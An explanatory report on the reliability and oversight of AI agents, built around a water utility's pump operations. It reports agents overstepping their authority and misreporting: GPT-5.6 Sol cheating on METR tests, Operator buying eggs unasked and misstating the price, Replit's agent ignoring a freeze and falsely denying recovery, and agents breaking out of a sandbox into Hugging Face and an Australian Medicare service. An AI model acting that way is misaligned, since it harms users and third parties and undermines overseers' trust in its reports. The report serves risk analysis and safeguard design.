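METR's time horizon puts the length of a task and the chance of success on one scale. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the agent runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method: METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

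P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A 50% horizon of 40 hours means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, so it doesn't show that a company can leave the agent alone for a week. Even at the 80% horizon, five independent jobs would all succeed only a third of the time.

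Whether such a rate is good enough for unattended work depends on what a failure costs. For example, if the agent saves 200 in staff time on every job, leaving it unattended pays when the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than 200.

| Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Longest suitable task, if h is 40 hours and β is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (somebody redoes a report) | 50% | 40 hours |
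| 1,000 (a needless visit by a fitter) | 80% | 10 hours |
| 60,000 (the water goes off) | 99.67% | 8 minutes |

The last row stretches the curve well beyond the range in which METR reports results, so it gives only a sense of scale.

Long time horizons have become difficult to measure. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and quotes METR calling its estimate "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR warned in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

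Cheating also makes horizon estimates uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. In unattended work, cheating is worse than an ordinary failure because the result looks like a success.

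In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the models still fail half of such tasks.

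The update also includes tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's own records suggest a shorter time horizon in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β at 1, the METR curve would give a success rate of about 93% for a three-hour task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one. This is consistent with acting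 being harder than watching, though two kinds of task at one company can't establish it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. He finds that the length of task agents could handle at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI estimates both the success rate and how long the tasks take humans, and its tasks are messier than ones a program can score. But the water company's jobs are messy too, so OpenAI's figures are a better guide for it than METR's curve.

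### How far away the missing nines are

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures no longer matter. They expect each additional nine (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) to be about as hard to gain as the one before, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach the required reliability.

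METR's trend gives a more hopeful estimate. On the curve with β at 1, each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a given short task. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% means cutting failures tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months each. Each further nine would take another year, so the nines would be equally hard, as Rabanser and colleagues expect, but achievable.

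This estimate assumes that the trend will continue and that the curve holds at very high success rates, where a few badly specified tasks can obscure the true rate. The barely rising reliability scores on GAIA and OpenAI's 46% suggest that progress on real work will be slower than the estimate implies. The company would be unwise to plan its staffing around the estimated date.

### Which weaknesses have eased

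Albayaydh and colleagues find the clearest progress on short, well-specified tasks. Models have become good at choosing a tool and filling in its values for a single call. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, success rose from about 14% to 62% in roughly 18 months for one specialised agent, while people succeed about 78% of the time. Coding agents have also improved, even after researchers allowed for leaked answers and weak tests. Those corrections can be large. In one case, they cut a reported success rate from 12.5% to about 4%.

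The remaining weaknesses mostly appear when an agent has to keep track of something. Models still do much worse on jobs that take many calls than on jobs that take one. In a 2025 study of web agents, the success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were placed within a long history, mainly because the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Teams of agents often do little better than a single agent because their roles are vague and information gets lost. Models also tend to invent missing values instead of asking for them. For example, a model booking a service might make up a cost limit if it was not given one.

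Much of this evidence comes from older models. The synthesis cites a success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 on travel plans with many conditions, but the best combination of a newer model and an external checker later reached about 65%. Frontier models now rival classical planners on fully described problems. There is stronger evidence that inconsistency will persist, since Rabanser and colleagues found it in models from 2026.

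More reasoning doesn't reliably help. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied. Albayaydh and colleagues see more promise in targeting a specific diagnosed weakness, for example by training models to resist injected instructions.

### How much testing a claim of reliability needs

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work. High levels take a lot of testing to confirm. If an agent succeeds in five out of five changeovers, then at the usual 95% confidence the company still can't rule out a true success rate of 55%. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in 300 changeovers, the company would need about 900 in a row without a failure.

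A station that changes pumps twenty times a year would need 45 years for that. Most of the evidence would have to come from a simulator, which contains only the faults its designers thought of. The company would also have to restart the count whenever the supplier updated the model.

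## Unauthorised and irreversible actions, and how they are limited

A company that can't prove its agent will never fail can still limit what the agent is able to do and how much each failure costs. The starting point is the agent's authority, the set of actions that the people responsible have permitted it to take. An agent can go wrong in relation to its authority in three ways:

- It does a permitted action wrongly. An engineer tells it to stop pump 1, and it stops pump 2.
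- It acts outside its authority. An engineer asks which pump is worn, and it stops the worn pump.
- It does a permitted action correctly, with an unwanted side effect. An engineer tells it to stop pump 1, and the sudden stop sends a surge through the main that cracks a pipe.

A check on the pump number would prevent the agent from stopping the wrong pump, but not from stopping the right one when nobody had asked it to and it had no permission to stop any.

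### Permitted tasks done wrongly

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes two cases from 2026 that involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked the agent for made-up records to test a program on his own computer. The agent ran the program's tests, and its cleanup afterwards emptied the users table in his live database, because the project's settings listed that database as the one for testing. In the other case, a second agent that was reviewing work got a folder's location wrong and began to delete Matt Shumer's files. He stopped it, but he had already lost a good deal.

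OpenAI acknowledged reports of "unauthorized" deletions and said that it was adding safeguards. Nobody had approved the loss of a live database, so the word fits the result. But cleaning up test data is a normal part of testing, and Lemos's agent went wrong by doing it on the live database. Whether an action counts as authorised therefore depends on how precisely someone describes it. The same command could be described as cleaning up after the tests, which was within the agent's task, or as emptying the live table of users, which was not.

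### Actions outside the agent's authority

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to another site and bought a dozen there, though Fowler had asked only for a search. The eggs cost $31.43 with the tip and fees, but Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and the company conceded that the safeguard had failed.

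The coding agent of the software company Replit did more damage that July, when it deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who was building a program with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model generates an explanation like any other text, so this is poor evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while in his own post, reproduced by LatestLY, he credits Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

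The cases of 2026 involved other people's systems. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests in a closed environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models behind the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reports that METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents appeared to recognise that they had no authorisation and continued because it would help them finish the task. By 28 July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached, according to Fortune (2026).

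OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training runs and found an intrusion from June. It had asked an experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

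Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The intrusion happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed the responsible agency at an address for public tip-offs, and staff there noticed the message a day and a half later. OpenAI's staff wrote in the email that the company had no evidence of access to credentials, but the company contradicted this in a later statement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had detected nothing, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

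Mint reports that Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. India's national cybersecurity agency found that agents under evaluation had entered live systems and exposed personal data. Financial Express notes that the affected organisations learned of this only from the AI providers. The agents were pursuing tasks their own developers had set, and the reports don't attribute any of the incidents to prompt injection.

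### A permitted action with an unwanted side effect

In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle the sale of a keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's address and agreed to a pickup that evening without telling him. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots Robb published. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. Twelve minutes later, the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

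Robb first objected that he had approved none of this. But after going through the records with Meta's staff, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" rather than a single approval when Muse asked for permission to message buyers, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* on the Czech site SMARTmania. He had also typed in the pickup address that the message template included. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy settings, and Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

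Muse had permission to send the messages, and the trouble came from what the messages did. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes the problem as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action in it. Meta and Robb could reasonably disagree about whether permission to message buyers includes agreeing a price. A person hired to sell the keyboard would probably have asked Robb whether it did.

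### Counting incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, whose count predates the Hugging Face intrusion, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI) and two from anonymous companies. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide it. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

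The list can't show how often agents overstep. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, but it listed only the most interesting of its own cases. Anthropic may account for a large share of the cases only because it publishes more detail. METR also counts only deliberate steps, so the list would exclude an accident like the one with Lemos's database, however much damage it did.

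The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used a looser definition and a larger source. According to *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the centre found nearly 700 incidents in over 18,000 conversations shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about 4%, but the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, because people tend to share conversations that went strangely.

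### Permissions and spending caps

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The aim is to remove, as far as possible, the agent's ability to take actions it isn't authorised to take. Operator could buy eggs because Fowler had logged it in to a grocery account with a saved credit card. Without the card, it could not have completed the purchase.

Real permissions rarely match a task that neatly. Few shops offer an account that can search but not buy, and an agent with full use of a browser can do nearly anything its user can. C also depends on what other people have left accessible. The Medicare service had never given OpenAI's model an account, so withdrawing the permissions OpenAI had granted would have changed nothing there. In the Indian cases, exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions helped the agents get in. News' *OpenAI apologizes to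 Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. These reduce C from the agent's side, but a model that researches public statistics needs access to public websites, and the Medicare statistics service was one of them.

A spending cap lets an agent pay only up to a set amount. A $20 cap would have stopped Operator from paying for the eggs, but a $50 cap would not. The total needs a cap as well as each payment. If the water company lets its agent order services at up to 8,000 each with no overall limit, ten needless orders can cost 80,000. The larger weakness is that a cap limits only spending, so it does not prevent harmful actions that involve no immediate payment, such as stopping a pump or sending somebody's address to a stranger.

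### Trial runs and undo

In a trial run, the agent works on a copy, or lists what it would do without doing it. Replit responded to the deletion with both, introducing separate test databases and a "planning-only" mode. The planning-only mode resembles Wu's rule that a component that can fabricate may propose an action but never execute it. Trial runs can fail, as when Lemos's agent mistook the live database for the test one. In the Hugging Face case, agents got out of a closed test.

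Even a well-separated trial covers only what the copy contains. The water company can test deleting old records on a copy and count what disappears, but it can't test an email to the contractor this way, because the result depends on what the contractor does next. Conditions may also change before the real run. If pump 2 trips in the ten minutes between the trial and the real run, a plan that passed its trial will cut off the water.

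Backups and undo functions reduce the damage from errors that other safeguards fail to prevent. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) considers them most important where no person reviews an action before it takes effect. How much data they recover depends on timing. If the company backs up its records once a day, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of readings on average. If it keeps each backup for 30 days and notices the deletion after 54 days, about as long as OpenAI took to record the Medicare intrusion, it may have no good copy left. The backups must also be out of the agent's reach, and somebody must know that they exist, since Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up on recovering his data.

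Undoing an action can restore data, but it does almost nothing about information that has already been disclosed. Robb can't take back his address now that the buyer has it. TechRadar mentions 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside hosting sites during research and evaluation. OpenAI can ask for those files to be removed, but this won't delete any copies people have already made.

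An action can also be reversible for only a limited time. The water company can cancel a service free of charge until the fitter sets out, so holding the agent's orders for an hour would give an engineer time to notice a bad one. That delay does no harm if the service is for next Tuesday, but it is too long if a bearing is seizing.

### When to ask a person

Human approval can stop any of the three failures, provided the agent asks and the person looks. It also takes up people's time, so the company needs a rule for when to use it. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and r the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

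p × L × c > r.

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches four errors in five, and a review takes 20 in staff time.

| | Stopping a pump | Filing a report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it goes ahead (L) | 60,000 | 400 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (c) | 80% | 80% |
| Average loss a review prevents | 960 | 6.40 |
| Cost of a review (r) | 20 | 20 |
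| Review it? | Yes | No |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in both columns, and only the loss from an error differs. Reviewing reports would be worthwhile if the agent got more than 6.25% of them wrong, while for pump stops an error rate of one in 2,400 is enough.

The cost of a review includes any losses caused by the delay. Suppose a bearing is seizing at night, and waiting ten minutes to reach an engineer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a failure that costs 100,000. The wait then costs 10,000 on average, far more than the 960 it saves, so the software should stop the pump without waiting for approval.

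The rule also shows when code can replace the reviewer. Most wrong stops at this station happen because the other pump is off. The precondition check described earlier might reduce errors from one in 50 to one in 5,000. A review would then prevent an average loss of 9.60, which is less than the 20 it costs.

But the rule only compares a review with no review, and it can't tell the company whether the agent should be doing the job at all. That requires a second test. If the agent saves an amount B on each job, a reviewed action is worth delegating when

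B > p × (1 − c) × L + r.

The reviewed pump stop fails this test because it saves 200 per job, while the errors the engineer misses cost 240 on average and the review costs another 20. The company should install the code first. Unreviewed stops would then lose only 12 each on average. The second test matters most where the reviewer is useless. If c is zero, the approval rule correctly rules out a review, but somebody could misread that as permission for the agent to go ahead.

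p is the hardest of the four quantities to know for a single action, because agents are often poor at recognising which jobs they will get wrong. The company can use an average from past jobs, but an average does not identify the unusual jobs that most need a reviewer.

### Whether people check what they approve

The value of c depends on the reviewer's attention, and each request from the agent uses some of it up. If the company made an engineer approve every report as well as every pump stop, and c fell from 80% to 20% as a result, each pump stop would lose 720 worth of protection. Ramgopal Rao, vice-chancellor of the Indian university BITS Pilani, writes in Financial Express that oversight works only if people have enough information and time to intervene. An engineer who sees only "Stop pump 1? Yes/No" isn't shown the state of pump 2 or given a reason to check it.

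There are few good measurements of careless approval. The closest large study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

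Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version. But this kind of supervision works badly for actions that finish before anyone can interrupt, such as a payment. The study also measures how often people switch approval off, not how often they click "yes" without reading, so someone who approves 500 requests unread would count as having kept approval on.

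To measure c directly, the water company could add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with execution disabled, and count how many the engineers reject. If they rejected 12 out of 20, c would be around 60%, though with so few cases the true value could easily be 40% or 80%.

By choosing "Allow Always", Robb in effect turned off approval for all later messages, including ones he hadn't imagined. A standing permission that expired after a day, or covered questions about the keyboard but not agreements, would have kept most of the convenience. Anthropic's study estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface appeared irreversible, which suggests that asking for approval in such exceptions needn't take much time. A language model classified the actions with limited knowledge of the circumstances, so some of the other 99.2% could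 also have been irreversible, such as changes to a live database that looked like a test one.

### Penalising side effects

All these limits rely on somebody foreseeing a bad action or spotting it in time. Researchers have also tried to make agents cautious about effects nobody listed. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. An action that wrecks something tends to change what the agent could achieve for many different goals, so the penalty may discourage damage even if the other goals are chosen at random rather than to reflect what people care about.

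Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. With N auxiliary goals, one version of the adjusted reward is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

R is the ordinary reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the water company's agent has to free space on the computer that stores the pump readings. It can compress last year's readings or delete them. Nobody has told it that the old readings matter. The two auxiliary goals are to report last year's energy use and to report this week's, and λ is 1.

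| Action | Task reward | Value for last year's report | Value for this week's report | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Delete | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The agent deletes the readings under the ordinary reward and compresses them under the adjusted one. With the adjusted reward, however, it still deletes them if λ is below about 0.57, and it does nothing if λ is above 16.

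The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A research agent that picked up another organisation's credentials could do much more than before, so it would be penalised even if the credentials helped with the research.

The method worked in small grid worlds, in tasks such as getting past a box without pushing it irreversibly into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in a larger simulation, where patterns grow and die by simple rules. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

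Outside such worlds, the quantities in the formula are hard to obtain. A grid-world agent can learn Qᵢ by trying the same few moves thousands of times. An agent that writes emails and database commands has an enormous range of possible actions, and nobody can let it learn their values by repeatedly deleting live databases. Errors in the estimates also cause errors in the penalty.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline. During a changeover, with pump 1 stopped and pump 2 still speeding up, an agent that stops acting may be more dangerous than one that carries on. And if a worn pump will fail without a service, servicing it changes a great deal compared with doing nothing, so the agent is penalised for the effect the company wanted.

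The auxiliary goals can also fail to capture the harm. If both goals in the example had concerned this week's readings, deletion would have carried no penalty. Muse could also have sent out Robb's address with almost no penalty, because the penalty measures changes in what the agent can do, and the harm to Robb hardly affects that.

### Permission by action or by system

Proposals for limiting agents differ on what should determine an agent's permissions. Ashank Desai, founder of the Indian IT company Mastek, argues in Financial Express that autonomy should depend on the consequences of each action. An agent could do routine, reversible tasks with few checks, but would need a person's approval for sensitive transactions and irreversible decisions. The Princeton researchers, including Rabanser and Kapoor, put more weight on the system as a whole. They would keep an agent in the test environment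 until it reached set levels on their four dimensions of reliability, and would repeat the tests periodically.

Their main distinction is between augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and automation, where nobody does. The more an agent does without review, the more reliable they would require it to be.

If the company grants autonomy separately for each type of action, it can start now, because it doesn't have to prove that the agent is reliable at everything before letting it file reports. Confirming even 99.9% reliability, the lower end of the Princeton standard for critical infrastructure, would take about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. A single reliability score would also count a misfiled report and a town left without water as one failure each.

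The case for judging the whole system is that actions combine. Muse sent a series of ordinary messages that together made an agreement, disclosed an address and set up a meeting. A list of permitted actions also doesn't show how often the agent will stay within it. The freeze on Lemkin's project restricted the agent's actions, but the agent didn't follow it.

The approval rule needs both kinds of information because the loss L depends on the action, while the error probability p depends on the system, including its tools and the checks around it. The two positions also partly agree, since the Princeton researchers would set their thresholds according to the agent's purpose. They differ most over an untested agent with a harmless job. Under Desai's approach it could start work straight away, while under theirs it would be tested first. For the water company's reports, it is cheaper to let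 the agent start and correct its mistakes.

Neither approach handles actions whose consequences depend on what else is happening. An agent with standing permission to stop either pump can cut off the water by stopping one after the other, even if it has passed every test of each action. The permission must therefore apply only while the other pump is running, the same condition that the changeover plan needed.

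## Systems that analyse but do not act

The water company could avoid most of these difficulties by not letting its software act. The software would report that a bearing is worn, perhaps with a recommendation, and an engineer would decide what to do and carry it out. Researchers who worry about far more powerful AI have proposed similar arrangements under the names "tool AI", "oracle" and "Scientist AI".

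### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen, who disagrees with him, quotes his comparison of a tool and an agent in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in most or all modern software. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, since it has no goal that a trick would serve.

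An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Gwern summarises the idea, people can easily isolate an oracle from the outside world, and checking an answer sometimes takes much less effort than finding it. But an oracle that aims to answer correctly might steer its users towards easy questions or make the world simpler to predict. For example, an oracle that forecasts pump failures could achieve a perfect record by persuading the company to switch off every pump.

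### How Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only give probabilities and would have no goals.

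It has two parts. The first is a world model, in a broader sense than the one used for planning. It proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data D, and gives each theory θ a probability. Theories that predict the data well gain probability, and longer theories start with less. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates how likely Y is to be true. Ideally, it averages over all the theories:

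P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, θ) P(θ | D).

Suppose pump 3 has started to vibrate. The world model assigns 80% probability to a loose sensor on a sound pump and 20% to a worn bearing. The company asks how likely the pump is to fail within a year if nobody services it. With the earlier failure rates, the answer is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, just above the 13.3% at which a service pays for itself. Software that considered only the more likely theory would have calculated 5%, and the company would not have serviced the pump.

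Separating the theories from the inference machine, a neural network, lets people read the theories even if they can't follow the network's calculations. It also leaves the network no legitimate choice of answer, because the data and the starting probabilities determine one correct value for each question. A real network would only approximate that value, so its errors could still influence what people do.

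*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for training. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from claims. A vibration reading enters the training data as a fact, but a contractor's statement that the bearing is worn enters as "the contractor wrote that the bearing is worn". The system then has to work out from all the evidence whether the bearing is worn.

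The second, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. If the company rewarded its software whenever a pump survived the year, the software could score better by exaggerating wear, because alarmed engineers would service more pumps. Software trained only to explain a fixed set of past records would not score better by exaggerating.

### What exists so far

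The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical safety argument. Training starts from a random network, so chance partly determines which predictor comes out. Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by their overall error and show that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. R is expected to be tiny because the harms considered require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge about a hundred exchanges with each of a hundred users.

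They acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop Scientist AI, adds in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument doesn't cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. For the water company, an honest mistake about a loose sensor is much more likely than a coordinated deception.

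According to THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero planned to start with open-source models and scale up with partners. In November 2026, its research page still listed no test of a working Scientist AI. The only experiment listed used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. This result may help to show whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design. The safety paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished method, and it leaves the experiments to future work. A related paper listed by Mila, a Quebec research institute, gives upper limits on the probability that an action does harm, but it also describes problems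 to be solved before a practical safeguard could use those limits.

### When waiting for a person costs too much

Gwern's first objection is that people want results, not advice. A driver wants to reach the destination, and the water company wants a working pump. Relying on a person to act also limits how much faster software can make the whole process. If software takes five minutes to recognise a seizing bearing and an engineer takes ten to respond, even instant software would only cut the total from fifteen minutes to ten.

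Whether the engineer is worth the wait depends on how often the software is wrong. The earlier approval rule compared the average loss that a review prevents, p × c × L, with its cost r, and the delay can be added as a separate term. If the engineer takes time t, and each unit of waiting costs k when the software was right, the decision is worth waiting for when

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × k × t.

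As before, the engineer catches 80% of errors and a review costs 20. Waiting costs 1,000 a minute when a bearing is seizing, which matches the earlier figure of 10,000 for ten minutes. Servicing a worn pump prevents losses of 30,000 over a year, so each day of waiting costs about 82 if the risk is spread evenly. Servicing a sound pump wastes 5,000, which is the price of 8,000 minus the small benefit to the pump.

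| | Stop a pump with a seizing bearing | Order a service for a worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong action | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of waiting if the software is right | 1,000 a minute | 82 a day |
| Longest worthwhile wait, software wrong 2% of the time | 58 seconds | 18 hours |
| Longest worthwhile wait, software wrong 20% of the time | 12 minutes | 12 days |

If the software is fairly accurate, an engineer who reads the report the same day should decide about servicing, but nobody at home at night can respond to a seizing bearing in time. A vibration switch that works only while the other pump is running could handle that emergency without an agent, and people could decide everything else.

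The company would also give up the staff time an agent could save. At 200 a job and twenty pump changeovers a year, the saving would be 4,000 a year for each station, but one extra outage every 15 years would cancel it out.

For many other uses, a system that can't act loses almost nothing. Gwern gives the example of an AI that picks out promising drugs, which doctors then test in trials. The trials take so long that a person's decision adds little delay. At the water company, a manager who wanted to compare electricity use in August and September needed only the answer. When a person makes the decision, somebody can also explain why the company chose one repair over another. Such an explanation matters more for a large purchase than for an emergency stop.

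### Learning by acting

Gwern's second objection is that systems that act will also become better at analysis, because they can choose what to learn from. A trial that researchers can stop early often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Neural networks likewise improved when they could concentrate on the relevant parts of their input. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer.

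Many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which stored examples to train on or how long to work on a question, change nothing outside the system, so a purely analytical system can make them too. Gwern notes that the short argument also assumes an agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The tests of tool use described earlier suggest that learning this is hard, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often called tools in tasks where it had correctly judged that it needed none.

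An analytical system can't experiment in the outside world by itself. Suppose the company wants to know how often pump 2 starts when switched on, and the true rate is 90%. An agent could test it every night and, after 30 nights, estimate the rate with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. If an engineer has to run the test and does so once a week, the standard error after four weeks is 15 points. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose that Scientist AI design experiments for people to run. Having people run them keeps most of the benefit when experiments are few and expensive, as in a drug trial, but much less when they are cheap and frequent.

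### Advice that works as an action

A system that only gives advice can still have a large effect on the world if people follow that advice. Gwern points out that navigation apps don't control traffic lights, but can make traffic in a neighbourhood much worse because so many drivers follow their directions. Bengio and colleagues also accept that an oracle acts indirectly through its users.

If the engineers at the pumping station carry out every recommendation without reading it, they catch no errors. At an error rate of 2%, wrong stops then cost the company an average of 1,200 per recommendation to stop a pump, as much as if the software had stopped the pump itself. The company also pays for the delay, so it would be better off with an agent and the precondition check.

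Removing the recommendation might help, because an engineer who receives only the vibration readings and the state of both pumps has to work out what to do. This takes longer but makes careless approval harder. A summary can also mislead by omission, a point Gwern credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. For example, a recommendation might include the savings from early servicing but omit that a fitter has dismantled the standby pump.

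### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with some programming skill can add the missing steps. For the pumping station, a short program would do:

1. Ask the predictor which permitted command is most likely to keep the pressure up this week.
2. Send that command to the station.
3. Add the new readings to the question.
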